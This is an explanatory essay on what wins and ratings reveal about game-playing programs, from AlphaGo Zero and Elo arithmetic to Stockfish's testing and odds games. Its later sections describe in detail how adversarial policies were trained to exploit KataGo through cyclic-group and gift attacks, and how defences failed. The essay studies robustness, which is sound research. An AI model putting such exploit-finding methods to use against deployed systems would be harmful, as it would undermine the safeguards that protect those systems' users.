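The human-trained network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, matching 54.3% of them compared with 49.0% for the self-play network. Yet the self-play program was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. This is good evidence that agreement with experts is a poor measure of playing strength.

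It is less clear which network better predicted the winners of professional games. The paper's text says the human-trained network did, but one of its tables gives the self-play network the smaller error, 0.177 against 0.207.

The comparison is fair in one important way, since both networks had the same architecture, but it doesn't show how useful human games can be at their best. The KGS collection consisted of amateur games, and its size and quality were fixed, while self-play kept producing new games that improved along with the program. The human-trained network also couldn't test its evaluations by playing, so if it overrated a position that human players avoided, it would never play a game that showed the mistake.

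### Why 100–0 doesn't settle the matter

In the project's best-known result, AlphaGo Zero trained for 72 hours and then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain the program's strength by saying that it is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The match can't establish this, because the programs also differed in ways other than their use of human data.

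The table compares AlphaGo Lee, the version that played Lee Sedol, with two later programs. AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. The AlphaGo Zero in the last column is a larger version that trained for 40 days. The ratings come from a tournament with five seconds per move.

| | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Zero, 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from human games | yes | yes, at the start | no |
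| Hand-designed inputs | yes | yes | no |
| Fast playouts to the end of the game | yes | yes | no |
| Network | two separate networks | one combined network | one combined network |
| Newer residual network design | no | yes | yes |
| Elo rating | 3,739 | 4,858 | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master both learned from human games, but Master's rating is 1,119 points higher. AlphaGo Zero is rated only 327 points above Master, so the gap between the two programs that used human data makes up more than three quarters of the gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero.

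Silver and colleagues also measured the effect of the network design. They trained four networks on the same set of self-play games, pairing the old or new design with separate or combined networks. The new design added over 600 Elo points, and combining the networks added roughly another 600. By the standard formula, a player with a 1,200-point lead wins about 1,000 games for every one lost, so these two changes alone could easily have produced a score close to 100–0.

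AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win over Master is more informative, since Master used the same architecture and learning algorithm. But Master also had hand-designed inputs and fast playouts, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of human data either. These experiments show at most that human games weren't necessary, not how much they would have helped or harmed an otherwise identical program.

In the same tournament, the 40-day network was rated 3,055 when it played the move with the highest p without searching, and 5,185 with search. This gap helps explain why π is a useful target. Search uses the network's current judgement to find much better moves, which the network can then learn to predict.

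### Amplification without a final score

Some AI safety researchers have asked whether a similar loop could train systems for tasks without a winner. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2019), Paul Christiano compares AlphaGo Zero with his own scheme, iterated capability amplification. He first published the post on 19 October 2017, the day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero.

His scheme starts with a weak system, such as one that answers simple questions. To answer a harder question, someone calls the system many times, first to break the question into parts and then to answer each part. The system is then trained to give the combined answer directly, and the process repeats with the improved system. The repeated calls correspond to AlphaGo Zero's search, and the training step corresponds to training p to match π.

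Christiano finds this attractive because it doesn't require writing down a reward function, a formula that scores the system's behaviour. He says it isn't clear where to get one that faithfully tracks what people care about. If thinking longer makes a well-intentioned system more capable without changing its intentions, repeating the process might produce a powerful system that still has good intentions.

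In a comment on the post, Charlie Steiner argued that AlphaGo Zero has an advantage here because in Go "eventually someone actually wins the game", which keeps the program's predictions from diverging from reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is, in a real sense, "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable.

Steiner later added that he had misunderstood Christiano's scheme. He had thought the system would search for self-consistent predictions, and hadn't realised that the idea was to break tasks into parts. This undermines his description of the scheme, but his point about Go is still right.

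Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked whether the scheme is also grounded, because at some point there is no system left to consult. Steiner replied that this may be true when collecting training data, but that a simulated game of Go has a winner even if both players move at random. Breaking a question into parts provides no equivalent signal. If the system splits a question badly and answers each part badly, it still produces an answer, and nothing in the process marks it as wrong.

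*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* gets one detail of AlphaGo Zero wrong. It says the program amplifies its judgement by combining tree search with "a rollout to see who wins". A rollout is a fast playout from a position to the end of the game. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used rollouts in their search, but Silver and colleagues state that AlphaGo Zero doesn't. Its simulations normally stop at a new position and evaluate it with v.

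AlphaGo Zero doesn't usually determine the winner before it chooses a move. It relies on estimates corrected by the results of earlier games, and the result of the current game can improve only its choices in later games. If those estimates are badly wrong about the positions its search can reach, the program may have to lose games before it improves.

### Checking who won is easier than playing well

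This kind of training works because identifying the winner is much easier than choosing good moves. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that no human Go player can tell AlphaZero what to play next. They argue that self-play could still make it superhuman because a computer can easily check who has won. Someone who has just learned the rules can count the stones and the surrounded points without understanding the moves.

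Even in Go, DeepMind had to choose the scoring rules carefully. Human scoring systems don't give a well-defined score if a game stops before the players have settled the borders of their territory. Experienced players usually settle them, but a program that begins with random moves can't be expected to. During training, AlphaGo Zero therefore used Tromp-Taylor rules, which can score any final board, and it stopped and scored any game that reached 722 moves. Its test games used Chinese rules.

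Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast games with tasks such as drafting a law or a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. An expert might have to read the whole document carefully to judge a single training example, and no simple check, like counting stones in Go, would let a beginner do it instead. The researchers propose having two AI systems argue over the document so that a person needs to check only a few sentences.

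## What can be inferred from a win

Anyone who knows the rules can check who won a game of chess or Go, but people usually want to conclude more than that. They cite wins in support of four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. This player won this game.
2. This player scores better than that one.
3. This move was right.
4. This strategy is perfect.

A single result settles only the first claim. It doesn't show that the winner played well. Magnus Carlsen won the 2026 world championship in Freestyle chess, where the pieces start in shuffled positions. FIDE (2026), the international chess federation, reported that he won the decisive third game from a "dead lost position".

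It takes many games to show that one player scores better than another. Showing that a move was right requires finding out what the alternatives would have led to. Perfection is even harder to prove, because the claim covers every position that could arise when the strategy is used, including those no opponent has yet reached.

### Turning a score into a rating

The Elo system links ratings to scores with a formula:

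E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is a player's lead in rating points, and E is the player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point. Equal players each expect 0.5, and a player with a 200-point lead expects about 0.76. The formula can be rearranged to get a rating difference from a score: D = 400 log₁₀(E / (1 − E)).

In December 2017 DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a champion program, winning 28 and drawing 72. Since a draw counts as half a point, AlphaZero scored 64 out of 100, which corresponds to a rating advantage of 400 log₁₀(0.64 / 0.36), or almost exactly 100 points. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who models chess play statistically, points out in *Truth From Zero?* (2017) that the match looks much more one-sided than one would expect from a 100-point advantage.

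Luck can still affect the score of a 100-game match. AlphaZero scored either 1 or ½ in every game, and with this mix of wins and draws, the standard deviation of a single game's score is about 0.22. For the average of 100 independent games, it is a tenth of that, which gives a 95% range of about 59.6% to 68.4%, or a lead of 68 to 134 rating points. The whole range favors AlphaZero, but chess programs can repeat long stretches of earlier games. If that happened here, the match contained less information than the calculation assumes.

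The range also doesn't reflect whether the conditions were fair, and playing more games under the same conditions would only have narrowed it. Critics complained that Stockfish had to spend one minute on every move, whether it was an obvious recapture or a critical decision. It also had no opening book or endgame tables, and only one gigabyte of memory for storing the positions it had evaluated, which was very little for a search running on 64 threads. The match is good evidence that AlphaZero was better than Stockfish in that configuration.

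A rating also only summarizes a player's results against particular opponents. The formula puts everyone on a single scale, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it predicts that A will beat C even more often. This prediction is often right, but it can be badly wrong when an opponent has been trained to find one program's weaknesses.

### Why draws make small differences hard to detect

Suppose a new version of a chess program is 2 Elo points better than the old one, and 75% of the games between them end in draws. The new version should score about 50.29%. In 10,000 games it would win about 1,279 and lose about 1,221, a lead of 58. Luck alone often produces a lead that large, since the standard deviation of the difference between wins and losses is 50.

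To separate this edge from zero at the usual 95% level, the developers need enough games for it to equal 1.96 standard errors. A single game's score has a standard deviation of 0.25 here, so the number of games is:

n ≈ (1.96 × 0.25 / 0.00288)² ≈ 29,000

Even then, the test would miss the improvement about half the time, because chance would push the measured edge below the threshold. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 59,000 games.

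Nearly all the information about which version is better comes from decisive games, the ones with a winner. About 7,250 of the 29,000 games are decisive. If 90% of games were draws and the new version still won the same share of the decisive ones, it would take about 72,500 games to get as many decisive games.

Draws also limit how large a rating gap can look. If two players draw 90% of their games, the better one can score at most 55%, even by winning all the others, which corresponds to a rating lead of only 35 points. Regan thinks frequent draws explain why AlphaZero was rated less than 700 points above the best humans in chess, while AlphaGo Zero was rated over 1,500 points above the best humans in Go.

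### How Stockfish's developers test changes

Stockfish's developers are usually looking for very small improvements. A good change typically gains between half a point and two points, according to *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, a discussion post about their tests. Reading through the games would hardly reveal a difference that small, so the developers have the new version play the old one on a testing system called Fishtest and use the results to decide whether the change passes.

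Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* explains that Fishtest uses a sequential test, which keeps checking the results and stops once they are convincing enough. Playing a fixed number of games would waste computing time on changes that are clearly good or clearly bad. The test compares two hypotheses, for example that a change adds no playing strength and that it adds a particular small amount.

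A simplified form of the test ignores draws and compares two hypotheses, that the new version wins 50% of decisive games and that it wins 51%. Each win is slightly more likely under the 51% hypothesis, so it adds ln(0.51 / 0.50), about 0.0198, to a running total. Each loss subtracts about 0.0202. If the developers accept a 5% risk of error in each direction, the new version passes when the total reaches 2.94 and fails when it reaches −2.94. After 10,000 decisive games, it would pass if it had won about 247 more games than it had lost, and fail if it had lost about 47 more than it had won. Between those margins, the test continues.

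Fishtest scores games in pairs. The two versions play the same opening twice, swapping colours, and the test counts the new version's total points from both games. This removes much of the noise from the opening. If an opening is so good for White that White always wins, every pair ends 1–1. Scoring those games separately would make the results look wildly varied, although they don't show which version is better. The developers report that scoring by pairs saves a lot of computing. According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a change goes through a test with little thinking time and then one with more.

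The developers also choose openings that give White a clear advantage, because balanced ones produce too many draws. Stefan Pohl, who compiled such a set from human games, wrote in *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework* that he expected it to cut the draw rate on Fishtest from around 90% to around 50%. The disadvantaged side is close to losing, so a small difference in skill is more likely to change the result.

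If White's advantage is too large, both versions win with White, and the pair is as uninformative as two draws. Pohl therefore settled on a moderate advantage in *Unbalanced Human Openings released*. *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions* tested one of the later sets by having two copies of Stockfish play 1,000 games from 500 openings, with one copy allowed to search twice as many positions per move. That copy won 416 games, drew 462 and lost 122. The author concluded that about a quarter of the openings were too lopsided for even the stronger copy to win the pair, so they could hardly reveal an improvement worth a point or two.

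The choice of openings also affects what the test measures. According to an announcement Pohl quotes, the new set would slightly favour changes that help in sharp positions. A change that passes has outscored the previous version from those openings and at those speeds. It will probably also help with other openings, speeds and opponents, but the test doesn't establish that.

### Draw rates in engine and correspondence chess

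Unbalanced openings probably also explain most of the fall in draws at the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), whose finalists play a 100-game match called the superfinal. The table gives Stockfish's results in several superfinals it won, as reported in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

| Season | Year it ended | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
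| 9 | 2016 | 17 | 75 | 8 |
| 16 | 2019 | 14 | 81 | 5 |
| 22 | 2022 | 28 | 63 | 9 |
| 25 | 2023 | 27 | 50 | 23 |
| 27 | 2025 | 35 | 47 | 18 |
| 28 | 2025 | 36 | 43 | 21 |
| 29 | 2026 | 41 | 36 | 23 |

Stockfish scored 54.5% in season 16 and 59% in season 29, so the rise in its losses from 5 games to 23 doesn't mean that it got worse. The programs play openings chosen for them. In season 27, for example, Jeroen Noomen selected the openings and the programs played each one twice, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025).

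Top programs still usually draw when they start from balanced openings. Pohl ran 1,000 fast games between Stockfish 16 and another top program, Torch 1, and 91.6% were draws. Stockfish's developers also fit a model that predicts results from the program's evaluation. In the build described in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), the model gives a 98.7% chance of a draw when Stockfish rates the position as exactly even with about three quarters of the material still on the board.

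Correspondence players have days to think about each move and may consult chess programs. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) puts the draw rate at around 98% in many correspondence tournaments. In *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, Tani (2026) noted with regret that every game finished by August 2026 in the 34th world championship final, 54% of the total, had been a draw. Earlier finals had a few more decisive games, with draw rates of 93.4% in the 30th and 87.5% in the 32nd, according to tables from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league. One player in the 32nd final lost 13 of his 16 games.

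These figures fit the common belief that chess is a draw with perfect play. They don't prove it, because correspondence players rely on similar programs and might all miss the same win.

Nickel organised a tournament to test a tiebreak system for draws. A player who finishes a drawn game with more material gets three points and the opponent gets one, instead of two each. This would extract more information from drawn games, but it would also give players a new reason to hold on to material, so the results would partly measure skill at a slightly different game.

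### Judging a move by the result

The credit assignment problem is the problem of working out how much each decision in a sequence contributed to the final result. A chess player may make 40 or more moves in a game, but the result is only a win, a draw or a loss. The winner may have played 40 good moves, or 39 good ones and a terrible one that the opponent failed to punish.

In AlphaGo Zero's training, a winner's bad moves received credit along with its good ones, but millions of other games could correct this. A commentator who has only one game can't make that correction. Judging the moves by the result can then lead to what psychologists call outcome bias, the common mistake of judging a decision by how it turned out. For example, betting all your savings on a coin toss is a bad decision even if you win.

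A fairer test is to return to the position and have the same players play many games after each candidate move. If one move leads to a win 52% of the time and another 50%, with no draws, it takes about 4,800 games after each move for the difference to reach 1.96 standard errors.

Even an unlimited number of games may give the wrong value for a move. Suppose a player in a won position is choosing between two moves. Move A wins against any reply, but the follow-up is difficult, and the player loses 30% of the time by mishandling it. Move B loses to exactly one reply, which opponents find 5% of the time, and wins otherwise. Move B therefore wins 95% of games and move A 70%, even though A is the better move with correct play.

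| | Result with perfect play | Actual win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Move A | win | 70% |
| Move B | loss | 95% |

After 1,000 games with each move, the player will have won about 700 games with A and 950 with B. Playing more games will only make B look more clearly better. But B is a mistake in the game-theoretic sense, because it turns a won position into a lost one.

For a player who only wants to win the next game against the same kind of opponent, B is still the better choice. The results show which move works better for these players, but not which move keeps the win against perfect play. A also becomes the better practical choice if opponents start finding the right reply more than 30% of the time, or if the player improves enough to mishandle A less than 5% of the time.

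Showing that A keeps the win and B doesn't takes exhaustive calculation of the kind used to solve games.

### Winning from positions that should be lost

Strong programs now regularly win games from starting positions that almost any expert would call lost. Contributors to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's methods, have built versions that give piece odds, which means they start the game with a piece missing. Nobody has proved that these positions are lost, but a master who lost a queen or a rook for nothing against another master would normally resign.

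The first two matches against Hikaru Nakamura and Aleksandr Lenderman below used knight odds. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* gives Nakamura's results. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports Lenderman's match, its *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports the rook-odds games in Jerusalem, and its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports Jeffery Xiong's games.

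| Opponent | Leela's handicap | Time for the human | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenderman, grandmaster | knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Nakamura, grandmaster | knight | blitz | won 14–2 |
| Nakamura, grandmaster | rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | won 9.5–4.5 |
| 17 players, up to international master | rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
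| Xiong, grandmaster | queen, with Xiong missing a knight | mostly 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | lost 20–14 |

Xiong was the only player to come out ahead in the queen-for-knight challenge, although several other grandmasters tried. According to Leela Chess Zero, Leela often aimed for closed positions, where the human had trouble making progress without giving back material. Wins against Leela took more than 70 moves on average.

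The Jerusalem games give some idea of how precisely the humans had to play. When the organisers checked the moves with Stockfish, every human who won had an accuracy score of at least 97%, and some players lost with scores of 90–92%. Leela kept the positions complicated until its opponents overlooked something.

Thinking time made a large difference to Leela's results. At rook odds, Leela Chess Zero estimates that Leela performed at a rating of 2909 in blitz against top grandmasters, but only 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. In a slow match at knight odds, grandmaster Joel Benjamin was leading Leela 4–3 with one game to play, according to a post quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). If the starting positions are lost, they are lost at any speed, so the extra time changed how often the humans made mistakes.

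*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) found that looking further ahead can even make a program worse at winning from such positions. In the experiment, Leela used two kinds of search to play a fixed opponent at queen odds. The table gives the percentage of games Leela won.

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
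| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

The deeper an ordinary search goes, the more it concentrates on the opponent's best replies. At queen odds, those replies refute almost every move, so a deep search is a poor way to find the move that will cause the opponent the most trouble.

Joshi's method, search-contempt, limits how well the imagined opponent plays. The program first searches the opponent's replies in the ordinary way. After a set number of visits to a position, it picks replies at random, in proportion to how often it had tried each one by then. The imagined opponent therefore keeps making plausible mistakes, while the program searches its own moves more deeply. Joshi reports that this added about 150 Elo points against human players online.

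### Whether results can show perfection

Results can prove that a player isn't perfect without anyone examining the moves. Suppose two programs play the same opening twice, swapping colours. If the opening is a draw with perfect play, a perfect player will get at least half a point from each game. If it is a win for one side, a perfect player will win the game in which it plays that side. Either way, it gets at least one point from the pair, so a program that gets less must have made a mistake in at least one of the games.

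Stockfish's developers say that Stockfish 19, released in 2026, gains up to 44 Elo points over Stockfish 18 and wins more than three times as many game pairs as it loses. Each lost pair proves that the version that lost it made a mistake, including the pairs that Stockfish 19 lost.

Winning or drawing a million pairs of games doesn't prove that a program plays perfectly, because its opponents may not have found its errors. Proving perfect play requires checking the program's play against every possible reply, as researchers did for checkers.

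Regan has tried to measure how far the best programs are from perfection by estimating the rating of perfect play. In 2017 he put it no higher than 3500 or 3600, assuming that a champion program with slightly randomised moves could score at least 10–15% against any strategy. TCEC rated Stockfish at 3226 at the time. By the Elo formula, an opponent that holds it to 15% is about 301 points stronger, and one that holds it to 10% is about 382 points stronger, which gives a ceiling of roughly 3530 to 3610. Regan describes this score as drawing two or three games in every 20, but a draw is worth half a point, so it would take four to six draws.

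In his newer notes, the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), Regan suggests a rating ceiling between 3500 and 4000. He calls a strategy "top-class" if it scores at least 25% on average against every possible opponent, and he thinks it plausible that Stockfish 17 meets this standard with enough thinking time and some randomisation. If so, no opponent could be more than about 200 points stronger, which puts the ceiling in the 3800s.

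The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on an assumption about every possible opponent, and ordinary matches test it against only a few. Almost all correspondence chess games end in draws, which is some evidence for the assumption because it suggests that careful players using programs seldom make a losing mistake. But those players weren't facing a perfect opponent trying to make them go wrong.

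Regan has also tried to estimate the highest possible rating from the moves themselves. He plots players' ratings against their average error, as measured by a chess program, and extends the line to zero error. The estimates vary widely. One recent set of games gives 3193, lower than the ratings of existing programs, and a set of online blitz games gives over 4600 on that site's own rating scale. He warns that the program evaluating the moves plays at only about 3100–3200 at his settings, so the method can't reliably measure anything better than that.

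Peter Gerdes, commenting on the 2017 post, objected that perfect play and the highest possible rating are different goals. A player who wants a high rating should try to get imperfect opponents to make mistakes. A perfect player only has to preserve the value of the position, and in a drawn position may do so by exchanging pieces until neither side can win. Such a player would never lose from a drawn position, but could draw many games against opponents whom a more cunning player would beat.

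Joshi's experiment supports this objection, since the search that assumed a fallible opponent won far more games than the one that looked for the best replies. Regan replied to Gerdes that his estimate avoids the problem because it covers any strategy, including one designed to set traps. It is therefore an estimate of the highest rating any player could reach, and a player who never makes a game-theoretic mistake could still be rated much lower.

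## Wins over ordinary opponents and losses to hostile ones

Someone who wants to beat a particular player can look for the kind of game that player handles worst. The player's rating is weak evidence of how such a game will go, because the player's usual opponents may never have tried it.

### Exploitability

Game theorists describe this weakness by a strategy's exploitability, which is how much it loses, compared with perfect play, to the opponent best suited to beat it. Count a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, and suppose the players take each side equally often, so that two perfect players average ½. If u(s, t) is the average score of strategy s against opponent t, then:

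exploitability of s = ½ − (the lowest u(s, t) for any opponent t)

Exploitability depends on a strategy's lowest score against any possible opponent, including ones nobody has built yet, whereas a tournament score is an average over the players who took part. A perfect strategy has an exploitability of 0, and one that loses every game to some opponent has the maximum, ½.

In rock-paper-scissors, a strategy can score well against most opponents and still be easy to exploit. Suppose a player always chooses rock against 100 opponents, of whom 90 always choose scissors, nine always choose rock and one always chooses paper. The rock player wins 90 games and draws nine, for a score of 94.5%. But the paper player would win every game between them, so always choosing rock is as exploitable as a strategy can be. If another scissors player replaced the paper player, the rock player's score would rise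 to 95.5% and the results would show no sign of the weakness. A player who chooses at random, with equal chances, has an exploitability of 0 but would average only 50% against the same opponents.

Imperfect Go players can beat one another in a loop, as paper beats rock, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper. A perfect player couldn't be part of such a loop. Some researchers had argued that these loops become rarer in games like Go as the players get stronger, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found one near the top in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a program that beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but their program loses to a novice.

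Nobody can calculate KataGo's exploitability exactly, because Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions and the calculation has to cover every opponent. Training an opponent gives a lower bound on it. If one opponent holds KataGo to a score of 3%, KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.47. If the training fails, KataGo may be safe, or the researchers may have missed its weakness.

### Training a program to beat KataGo

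Wang and colleagues trained their program, which they call the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. It could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

The adversary used the same kind of search as KataGo, except that it predicted KataGo's moves with KataGo's network and used its own network only for its own moves. A program that learns by self-play normally uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy of itself.

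The adversary started as a random network, which would lose practically every game to KataGo. The team therefore trained it first against an early, much weaker version of KataGo, available because the program's whole training history is public. Once the adversary was winning often enough, they switched to a later version, and eventually they also let KataGo search more deeply. The adversary could learn something even from lost games, because KataGo's training method includes extra prediction targets, such as which player will own each point at the end.

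An earlier adversary had won by getting KataGo to pass too soon under the computer scoring rules, so the team gave KataGo a rule against early passes and trained a new adversary. This training took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The table shows how often the new adversary beat KataGo without the added rule. The adversary examined 600 positions per move throughout.

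| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The team estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 positions per move. At 10 million positions, one move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary's 72% win rate comes from only 50 games, so its true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but it was clearly ahead.

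If the players took each colour equally often, the 97.3% win rate means that KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.473, out of a possible 0.5. By the Elo formula, the adversary should also be rated about 620 points above KataGo. Yet one of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the adversary by 36.5 points with Black and by 65.5 points with White. In a month of public play on the KGS server, the adversary played more than 2,300 games and was ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Its search still assumed that human opponents would play like KataGo, which may have hurt its results a little.

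### What KataGo misjudges on the board

In Go, stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group and are captured together. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them. Most groups branch like a tree. The adversary wins by getting KataGo to form a ring, a group that loops around some enemy stones and connects back to itself, and then surrounding the ring from outside.

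Wang and colleagues describe one such game in detail. KataGo had Black and examined 1,600 positions per move:

1. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo put its own chance of winning above 90% before move 10.
2. At move 20, White began building a small square group that any strong player would consider dead. White played most of its other stones close to the edge, which gave KataGo the centre.
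3. From move 74, White used the dead-looking stones to help surround Black's stones in the top left. This took more than 100 moves. Black's stones there became a ring, cut off from Black's other groups.
4. Until White played move 189 of the game, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. It played elsewhere, and after move 189 the ring could not escape.

The team thinks that even a player with only a few months' experience might have found a saving move. In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

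More search should help, since the capture follows from the rules and KataGo's search could in principle find it. But the search concentrates on moves that the network rates highly and uses the same network to evaluate most lines. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search has to follow the right line almost to the capture to correct that error.

Examining more positions per move helps KataGo avoid the trap when the trap is short. The team took six positions in which only three moves separated KataGo's losing mistake from the capture. KataGo avoided the mistake in five of them when it examined 500,000 positions per move, and in the sixth when it examined 2.5 million. Against versions of KataGo that searched more, the adversary won with longer traps, and the average gap between the mistake and the capture grew from 6.4 moves to 8.4. The team then took five positions from games that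 KataGo had lost while examining a million positions per move. When KataGo was allowed to examine a billion, it still chose a losing move in all five.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs like it have trouble judging groups that loop back on themselves, which are normally very rare. The network seems to contain some trace of this problem. The researchers compared its internal activity on a ring and on an almost identical position with one stone changed to break the ring. The activity was similar until layer 26, where a few channels responded very differently. Later training against the attack changed the activity in those channels in a similar way.

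Older and weaker versions of KataGo weren't always easier for the adversary to beat. At one stage of training, its win rate was rising against recent versions without search but falling against a much earlier one. The team's Go expert thinks the older version survived because, like a beginner, it made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, and some of them happened to save the threatened group.

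### Other programs and unaided humans

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both strong programs from other teams. These scores are low, but a player at beginner's level should win hardly one game in thousands against such programs. The adversary was also handicapped because its search predicted KataGo's moves instead of those of the program it was playing.

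A person could adapt the attack better than the adversary program could. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games on KGS against a top-ranked KataGo program run by someone outside the team. He even won when he gave KataGo nine handicap stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they examined 100,000 positions per move. Other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

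Pelrine learned a general plan that worked against programs whose networks he couldn't inspect, so the adversary had not merely memorised a sequence of moves that KataGo answers badly.

### Attempts to repair the flaw

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in the middle of a cyclic attack. The original adversary lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that examined just 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 processor-days, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same version when that version examined 4,096 positions per move.

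In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later versions and tried two of their own. They attacked each defended program with newly trained adversaries.

| Defended program | Attack | Positions the defender examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
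| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, newly trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer-based program | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The team considers KataGo superhuman from about 64 positions per move, so every row for KataGo is well above that level.

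The December 2023 version of KataGo had over twice as much training on cyclic positions as the May version. Tseng and colleagues report that it never lost to the original adversary, but that further training raised the adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%, using only 8% as much computing as the defence. The adversary's new strategy was a slight variant of the old one.

The December version also lost to the gift attack, which doesn't involve rings. In this attack, KataGo lets its opponent capture two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back. The superko rule forbids that recapture because it would recreate an earlier position, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under superko, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. The gift wouldn't have helped KataGo even without the rule. Training this adversary used 6% as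 much compute as training KataGo. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more deeply.

Tseng and colleagues then alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each defensive stage, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen adversary and the rest against itself. After nine rounds, it could beat every adversary from the earlier rounds if it searched a little. But the ninth adversary reached a 90% win rate against the final defender with less search than the table shows. Training that adversary took 26% as much computing as training the defender.

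A newly trained adversary that had never played any of the intermediate versions also arrived at a cyclic attack, using less than 5% of the defender's compute. The defence did some good, since this adversary almost never won when the defender searched more deeply (the 4% in the table). To a human, the variations from round to round look minor and are equally easy to defend against, but KataGo apparently had to learn many of them separately.

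Generating the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defensive training. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a way to generate attacks with less computing might produce enough variety to make KataGo safe. Their experiments don't rule this out, because defending against any one fixed attack took little computing.

KataGo and the other programs that people had beaten with rings use convolutional networks, though this is only probable for the closed-source ones. A convolutional network processes the board by repeatedly combining information from neighbouring points. Wu proposed that such a network might learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is alive, which fails on large groups.

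Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a design that can directly relate distant points on the board. The program learned only from its own games. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans when it examines 32,768 positions per move, and it won two of three games against professionals. It still lost 78% of games to an adversary adapted to it, and it misjudged rings of stones even on an 11×11 board. The original adversary, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the new program examined 512 positions per move.

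### Network design or self-play

The transformer experiment is good evidence that convolution isn't necessary for the flaw. Convolution could still make it worse, and Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would avoid it. They consider self-play a likely cause, because an opponent with the same strength and way of evaluating positions may never explore the plays that would expose a shared mistake.

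Misjudging the ring would then be another error that survives because self-play avoids the positions that would reveal it. To win by capturing a ring, a player has to give up most of the board long before the capture, and neither side has a reason to try this if both consider the ring safe. Some idealised forms of self-play have been proven to converge on unexploitable play, but the proofs don't apply to KataGo's training.

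Every program in these experiments learned by self-play, so testing whether self-play is the cause would require an equally strong program trained another way, for example against a varied population of opponents. If that program also misjudged rings, the cause might be neural networks in general. The repeated rounds of attack and defence already added games against a different opponent, but they weren't enough to fix the weakness.

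KataGo's training on difficult positions has continued since 2024. Members of an online computer Go community look for positions it misjudges so that its developers can train on them. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz in August 2026 that the most obvious attacks no longer work against KataGo. He believes many other weaknesses exist, though most are probably harder for people to understand than the ring.

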